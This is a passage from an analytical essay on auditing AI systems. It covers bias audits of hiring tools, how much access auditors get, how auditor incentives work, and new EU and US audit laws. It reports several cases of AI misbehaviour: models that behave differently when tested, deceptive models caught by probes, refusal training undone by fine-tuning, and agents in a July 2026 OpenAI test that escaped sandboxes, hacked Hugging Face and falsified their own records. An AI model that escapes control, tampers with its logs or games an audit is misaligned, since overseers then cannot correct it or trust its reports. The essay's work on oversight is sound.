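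Alternatively, a trusted outside body, such as a statistics office or a university, can hold the data on race or disability. The employer sends it the tool's decisions under code numbers. The outside body matches them with its own records and returns only the totals for each group, so recruiters never see an individual's answers. Records that don't match become missing data again, and applicants have to trust an organisation they may never have heard of. Totals can also reveal an individual's result. If a table shows one Native American applicant and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that person applied also knows they were not selected. Local Law 144 creates this risk because it requires employers to publish the figures for even the smallest groups.

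### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to use data on race, health or religion unless an exception applies. An auditor may therefore need information that the employer had no right to collect.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier to use sensitive data to detect bias. The amendments extend the legal basis for doing so, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new Article 4a allows such use only "on an exceptional basis", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm DLA Piper explains that makers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if they could not detect bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

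The change was controversial. The European Commission had proposed giving the permission to makers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. Data-protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems with the AI Act but warned that this must not weaken people's rights, according to an article on Mondaq. The digital-rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data.

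The critics are right that a file of applicants' ethnicity and health is dangerous if it leaks or reaches a recruiter. But without some such data, rejected applicants, whom privacy law is also supposed to protect, will struggle to prove that a tool discriminates. The requirement to try other data first is a reasonable compromise. It should not stop an auditor from measuring actual selection rates, because synthetic applicants can't supply them, as New York's random scores show. The amendment doesn't solve the problem of missing answers, however, because applicants can still decline to provide the data.

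### Choosing the data or model that looks best

Each decision about data also gives a company a chance to improve its result. Gerchick and colleagues discuss the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that produces the most attractive figures. An auditor could calculate the ratios for several periods, groups of employers or cut-off scores and publish only the best set, and readers of the report would not know about the others.

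The choice of comparison group can also change the impact ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 44 per cent, the lowest group's ratio is 0.73 against the top group but 0.88 against the middle one. The law requires comparison with the top group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different interpretations of which groups can serve as the comparison, not to dishonesty.

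A vendor that tests several versions of a tool and publishes only the best result can mislead people even when every calculation is correct. Suppose five versions all have a true impact ratio of 0.8, and the vendor tests each one on a different set of 200 men and 200 women. The best of the five will typically show a ratio of about 0.91 by chance, so publishing that result would make the tool look fairer than it is.

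But trying several versions is often a good idea. Under the federal guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally good at picking workers. The vendor in the example can avoid misleading anyone by retesting its chosen version on new applicants and publishing that second result. It should also say how many versions it tried.

A regulator could go further and require the auditor to name the data, cut-off score and comparison group before seeing any results. This would still not reveal the audits that companies do not publish. One auditor in New York declared that tools "passed" even when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Every tool may have met the auditor's standard, but an employer that received a bad result could also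 have stopped using the tool and published nothing.

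## What the auditor is allowed to see and test

An auditor can work out a hiring tool's impact ratios from a spreadsheet of past decisions without running the tool. To find out why it rejects more women, or what it would do with next year's applicants, she needs access to the tool and perhaps to the people who built it. The company decides how much access she gets, unless a law requires more.

### Levels of access

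| What the auditor gets | A question she can answer | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Does the same résumé get a different answer under a different name? | Why, and what happens with inputs she did not try |
| The scores or probabilities behind each answer (grey-box access) | Did the candidate narrowly miss the threshold? | How the model arrived at the score |
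| The model's internals (white-box access) | Does the model register an applicant's race even if its answers never mention it? | Why the developer built it that way |
| Training data | Which groups are missing, and does the data contain illegal material? | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents, including code and internal test results | What was the model meant to predict, and which faults did the developer know about? | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
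| Logs | What did the system do to real people, and which version did it? | What it would do in a new situation |
| Staff | Why did the team choose this design over another? | Whether their account is accurate |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to training data, documents and similar background "outside-the-box access". An auditor can have plenty of one kind of access and none of another. If she had every document but could not run the model, she could learn what the developer intended it to do but not whether the model does it.

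Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. Adding access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is like letting the tester inspect every part of the car too. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data or code. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, so the auditor has to test the finished model.

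An auditor can still learn things from documents that testing would miss. Around 2017, part of Facebook's news-feed software counted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could at least have asked the company to justify the weighting.

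### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access can't do a rigorous audit, mainly because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose she sends a chatbot n typical requests and sees no harmful answer. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as f, where:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / n

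Even after 3,000 harmless answers in a test, the rate of harmful answers could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give 1,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, so it doesn't account for failures that only unusual wording triggers.

White-box access lets the auditor examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference is weak evidence about the conversations she didn't try. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal numbers differ between the two groups. If no classifier can predict the user's politics from those numbers, the model probably has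 no basis for treating the groups differently. This is stronger evidence than comparing answers alone, although methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have almost completely undone this training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only ask questions sees the refusals and may never discover that the model can do what it refuses to do. This matters most for a model that anyone can download or that somebody might steal.

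Cen and Alur agree that a black-box test can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. But they point out that such tests have practical advantages. The auditor can use the same test on many products and repeat it after the developer redesigns the model, all without seeing any code. They go too far, though, when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". A model may detect a test and behave differently, and a company may give the auditor a different model from the one its customers use.

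### Why companies set limits

Companies worry that giving auditors access could expose trade secrets, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable of these. Training data and logs may contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. Someone who obtained a copy of a model could also study it for weaknesses or run it without its safeguards.

Some laws protect companies' confidential information. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires certain businesses to assess risks to privacy but does not make them reveal trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep company information confidential.

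These are good reasons to stop an auditor from copying a model or publishing its code, but weaker reasons to stop her from looking at them, because the company's own staff do so every day. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Companies also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing trade secrets.

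The effect of a company's refusal to give an auditor access depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which one claim stands until the evidence overturns it. A company can benefit from withholding evidence if the law presumes that its tool is fair, but it has a reason to give the auditor access if it has to show that the tool is fair.

### Trading access against data and computing power

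An auditor who can't see a model's internals might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how far this works.

One study used a small neural network, called a probe, in place of a human auditor and trained it to answer one audit question about other models. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They trained new probes for every combination and scored them on cases not used in training.

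A neural network calculates its answer in layers, each passing numbers to the next. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added scores or probabilities, and further levels added the internal layers one at a time, starting nearest the output.

| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More data and computing power |
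| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | More access |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one internal layer |

The fairness gap was the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 is roughly ten percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is measured from the model's outputs. The auditor's main difficulty is random error, which a larger sample reduces, as it does for impact ratios.

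Access mattered far more for detecting falsified answers, where a simulated developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different query than the auditor's. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, here the chance that the probe ranks a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Together, these raised the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access could still miss many falsified answers.

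The lie-detection task used transcripts in which a language model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. They did slightly better, at 0.92, with only 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. More transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting the new kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not help with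 a model that lies for another reason. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 figure would be far too confident in the probes.

These figures will not carry over directly to real audits. The fairness and falsification tasks used small classifiers trained on artificial data, with only five facts about each case. The lie-detection task used full-size language models, but its transcripts came from a benchmark. The researchers also trained the probes on cases where they knew the right answer, which a real auditor often doesn't. The study did not vary access to training data, documents or staff. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that one level of access suits every audit. An auditor measuring selection rates could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but one who suspects the company of falsifying answers should not.

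### When a system behaves better under audit

A company could mislead an auditor without falsifying answers, by letting her test a more cautious version of the model than the one customers use or by giving her only the records that look good. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Test results can also be misleading even if the company is honest, if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

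The auditor's best protection is evidence the company did not select and could not prepare. She can draw her own sample of records, compare the system's answers in the audit with logs from real use, and send some of the same requests from an ordinary customer account without warning. She should also confirm that the version she tested is the one in use. White-box access helps because, as Goyal and colleagues note, many layers of calculation would be harder for a developer to fake than a single answer. She still needs many samples to check whether the layers are consistent with one another.

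### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They describe the terms of their investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

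The team was originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

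OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they reported gaps, it gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

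The team had good reason to check, because some of the agents had tampered with their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although the falsifications the team found were small and easy to spot.

The team could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The team found the agents often unreliable and expects that some errors remain.

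The agreement excluded the questions that bear most directly on OpenAI's conduct, so the investigators did not assess its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fills some of these gaps. It states that agents first used such a message board in May, that an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, and that OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring models' reasoning to the tests in question. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to validate its understanding, but METR's team did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

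OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that an existing standard for independent evaluations can't deal with this kind of pressure.

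The investigation produced good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but very little evidence of how well OpenAI had guarded against it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI in September with questions, including about the restrictions on the investigators.

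The terms of access are now being negotiated across the industry. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators working inside AI companies have full editorial control and disclose what access they had. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

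### Giving access without giving the model away

An auditor can study a model's internals without having her own copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe a service in which she sends her analysis to the company's computers, which run it and return the results without releasing the weights. She could first develop the analysis on a mock model with mock data. But some results would let her reconstruct parts of the real model, so somebody has to settle disputes about what she may request.

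Auditors can also work at the company's offices, as METR's team did. Nuclear energy provides a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site work costs more than remote access, but it gives auditors more freedom and makes leaks less likely.

Contracts can add penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. A confidentiality clause should protect the company's secrets without letting the company control the auditor's conclusions, or it could bury a bad result. The auditor must also be free to describe what access she had, because readers need to know this to interpret her findings. "We found no evidence of bias" means much less if she sent 50 queries than if she examined a year of logs.

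### Researchers who work without permission

Many of the best-known AI audits, including Gender Shades, came from outsiders who had no agreement with the companies they studied. A company can't choose these researchers' questions or edit their reports, but it can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that some audits of this kind risked breaking American computer-misuse law.

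In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. They looked at, among other things, auditors' privileges, such as access, legal immunity and protection against retaliation. They criticised AI policy for concentrating on audits that companies control, and for admitting too few kinds of outsiders when it admits any. For example, they said the Digital Services Act gave special access only to academic researchers.

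Legal immunity for anyone who claims to be a researcher would also protect people who steal data or look for weaknesses to exploit. A workable law could protect people who test in good faith, collect no more personal data than they need, and report dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them. It would probably help fairness audits most, because Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that such audits depend more on the number of queries than on access to a model's internals. Researchers would also need the company to allow enough queries, because immunity would be of little use if their accounts stopped working after the first hundred.

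## Who carries out the audit and who pays

Researchers who work without a company's permission can investigate any question they like, but they have little money or access. Auditors whom the company hires get both, but they have a reason to please it, because a company that dislikes their findings can hire someone else next year.

### Who could do the work

| Auditor | Knowledge and access | Independence | Cost |
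|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | They know the system best and can see almost everything | Their employer sets their pay and can bury the report | Lowest, because they need no contract and little time to learn the system |
| A firm the company hires | It learns the system during the audit and sees what the contract allows | It takes no orders from the company but depends on its fees | High, and the company pays |
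| Public inspectors | They can have legal powers to demand records, but often lack specialists | They owe the company nothing, though politicians control their budget | High, and taxpayers or a levy pay |
| Journalists and academics | They often know most about the people affected and least about the system's internals | Usually the strongest | Grants and newsrooms pay, so the work is irregular |

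Lawmakers mostly choose hired firms to carry out audits, partly because governments have too few inspectors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early draft of the state's law on AI auditors, cites the state government's limited resources and expertise as a reason to ensure that qualified private auditors are available.

A client's money can affect an auditor's judgement even without a bribe. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged the companies and the other investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. The hope of future access can have a similar effect, as METR admitted after its investigation at OpenAI.

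### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on paying auditors comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

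Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
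- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of those plants as well, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
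|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

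Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it, so better auditors can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped, although the researchers give good reasons to think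 those readings were genuine.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because an honest report didn't matter to a plant unless the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or ordered utilities disconnected in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

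### Why the four changes worked together

The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests why they would need one another. A purely selfish auditor gives a false pass when:

value of pleasing the client > chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor gains from a false report, because the plant can neither rehire the auditor nor cut its fee. Backchecks raise the chance of getting caught, and good pay raises the loss if that happens, because the auditor's work is more profitable. If the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to keep a selfish auditor honest. Higher pay alone would achieve little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still file false reports.

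The evidence that the bonus helped is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but not at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole package at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### What carries over to AI

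AI audits involve almost the same conflict of interest. Like a textile plant, an employer that needs a bias audit wants a clean report at a low price, and its auditor wants to be hired again next year. The study also shows that auditors can routinely file false reports even when they must be certified, face limits on repeat business and risk losing their licence. A register of AI auditors may therefore not be enough to ensure honest reports.

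Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Two technicians can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days apart and compare the results with a legal limit. A second auditor can also recalculate an impact ratio from the same hiring records, which may even be easier because the records don't change between audits. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer has managed its risks adequately, and a bonus for agreement would reward each of them for guessing what the other will write.

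Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, and each visit took about a day. An audit of a frontier developer takes months and requires rare skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business. The experiment lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether the colleges would eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

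The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution and chose not to. But nobody knows how many bad AI audits come from dishonesty and how many from inexperience. Better incentives would help much less with inexperience than with dishonesty.

### The American overseer of accountants

After Enron collapsed, the United States continued to let companies pay their own auditors but created a body to oversee those auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it. The Act also stopped auditors from selling some kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen had done at Enron.

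Congress did not change who hires the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress left this requirement out of the Act. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of when they published their study in 2013, companies hired their own auditors directly.

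Reputation does not always keep auditors honest without an overseer. Some economists expect it to, particularly in a market with a few large firms that have famous names to protect, but Arthur Andersen was one of those firms and still approved Enron's misleading accounts. The accounting board is therefore a useful precedent for AI, although it began with a large profession, agreed accounting standards and a long list of companies to charge, and an AI equivalent would start with very little of this.

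### Europe lets most makers check themselves

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and welfare, the system's maker carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality-management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The Act does not require the staff who do the check to work separately from those who built the system, so the assessment may not be an audit in the usual sense.

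Some assessments involve a notified body, which is an outside testing organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved. Notified bodies must assess many AI systems built into products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The maker of a system that identifies people from their faces or other biological traits can assess it without a notified body only if the maker fully follows official standards, which Europe is still writing. If police or immigration authorities will use such a system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

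The maker pays the notified body, with lower fees for small companies. The body must be independent of the maker and its competitors, and it can't sell advice on the systems it assesses. The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for auditors of large online platforms. An auditor can't sell a platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

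According to the AI Act's preamble, lawmakers limited the role of outside certifiers, at least initially, because of their current level of experience. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for more uses. Because the duties have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, no one will know for some time how well self-assessment works.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

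In July 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law took many of its core duties from the other two states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California considered requiring a yearly audit in its 2025 law but dropped the idea before the law passed.

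The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

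These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire the auditor. The audit clause does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. A "financial interest" clearly includes shares, but the Act does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting to a client it audits, as Arthur Andersen did.

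The standard is also weak. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although Lam and colleagues found no agreed standards for AI audits. They mainly check whether the developer has published and followed its own safety framework. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but lets the company set the thresholds, so a developer that promises less will find its framework easier to follow. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal more than checking documents would.

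The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require her to read the material on its premises. These restrictions are understandable for secrets that a thief could use. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes, and nobody could check her work.

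### California registers auditors but requires no audits

California began by passing laws about the auditors themselves. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two such laws in September 2026.

The registration law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits from January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't examine their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. People who were responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months can't take part. Auditors must describe in their report anything they could not examine, and keep their evidence for ten years.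 The public can report misconduct, and an auditor may be removed from the register for it.

The state registers auditors without testing their competence. Each auditor supplies its contact details, a short description of its services and its standard procedure, which the state publishes with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor. Audits must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency adds a stricter rule. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

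The other law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher tier called independent verification organisations. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for recognising auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which the agency reviews. The organisations can accept payment from the company they audit at "reasonable market rates", provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. A previous draft ruled out financial dependence on the company, but the enacted text mentions only operational and management dependence. Requiring a market rate offers little protection, since the rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements.

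Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. A company might hire one anyway because a proper audit counts as evidence in its favour if somebody sues over harm, although it doesn't settle the case. Early drafts of SB 813 went much further and would have given the makers of certified models a defence or a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. That would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them, so the legislature was wise to drop the provision.

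| | Who can do the check | Who pays | What independence means | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually the maker; sometimes a notified body | The maker | Nothing for self-assessment; a notified body can't advise on such systems | The Act's requirements, with official standards to come |
| Illinois Act | Any firm with relevant experience | The developer | No financial interest either way; no fee that depends on the result | The Act and the developer's own framework |
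| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Usually the company | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing one's own work | Industry standards, where they exist |
| California SB 813 | Auditors the state recognises | The company can | No operational or management dependence; no fee that depends on the result | Methods the auditor proposes |

### A profession that barely exists

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Industry groups had made the same point in California. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations call the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". These groups wanted auditors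 to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for negligence. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, prefers impact assessments to outside audits of private companies.

They were largely right about the facts, and the EU's lawmakers had reached a similar view of their own certifiers. It is less clear that audit requirements should wait until the profession exists. Few people will train for a job that nobody has to pay for, so the wait could be indefinite. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the Californian register, expects people to move into auditing once there is a market for it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

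A legal requirement will probably produce enough auditors but may not produce good ones. Gujarat had plenty of certified auditors, and they competed by charging less than an honest audit cost. The industry groups' demand for professional discipline is therefore their strongest point, but it is hard to reconcile with their opposition to AB 1405, a bill that begins to provide that discipline. Timing is also a problem, because the first Illinois audits are due a year before California's register opens, and the Illinois audit clause doesn't create a register.

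### Licences, pooled fees and the cost of both

Accreditation would go further than a register, because an outside body would check an auditor's competence at the start and keep checking it. In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency recommended work on certifying AI auditors. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress published a draft bill under which a federal centre would license the auditors of frontier developers, set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their results and suspend auditors who break the rules. This is the closest of the current American proposals to an accounting board for AI, though each developer would still hire its own auditor.

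Anthropic, which would itself be audited, has proposed exploring licences and paying evaluators from government money or a common pool. With pooled fees, no auditor would depend on one developer's goodwill, as long as developers didn't control the pool. But if developers could still choose their auditors, audit firms would have the same reason as before to be lenient.

Companies object to the cost of audits, and a fixed cost favours large firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that its second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more. For the smallest company the Illinois Act covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, but for a start-up with revenue of $5 million it would be 20 per cent. The Act largely avoids this problem because start-ups below its threshold do not need an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that the largest developers find the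 expense acceptable. Developers could share the cost more fairly through a pool. For example, a levy of 0.05 per cent of revenue would collect $250,000 from a developer with revenue of $500 million and $25 million from one with revenue of $50 billion.

The same problem affects auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that the register proposed in an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees had to cover that and 50 auditors signed up, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily pay this, but a university group or a small specialist might give up. California could avoid this by charging auditors according to their income, or by paying part of the cost from taxes.

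Fully random assignment of auditors to frontier developers is premature while only a handful of organisations can do the work. A licensing body could instead approve each appointment, fix its length at several years and forbid the developer to dismiss an auditor over her findings. Gujarat's approach is better suited to bias audits of hiring tools, because they are numerous and consist mostly of standard calculations. A city could collect the fees, assign the auditors, and have a university recalculate one audit in five from the original records.

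## What happens after an audit

After an auditor finds a fault, someone has to publish the finding, the company has to respond and correct the fault, an outsider has to test the corrected system, and a regulator or court may impose a penalty. The process can stop at any of these steps.

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company withholds the report or quotes only the flattering parts | HireVue put its audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement |
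| Response | The company picks the advice it likes | Facebook agreed to adopt only some recommendations from its civil-rights audit |
| Correction | The repair creates a new fault | Amsterdam's corrected welfare model became biased against women and Dutch applicants |
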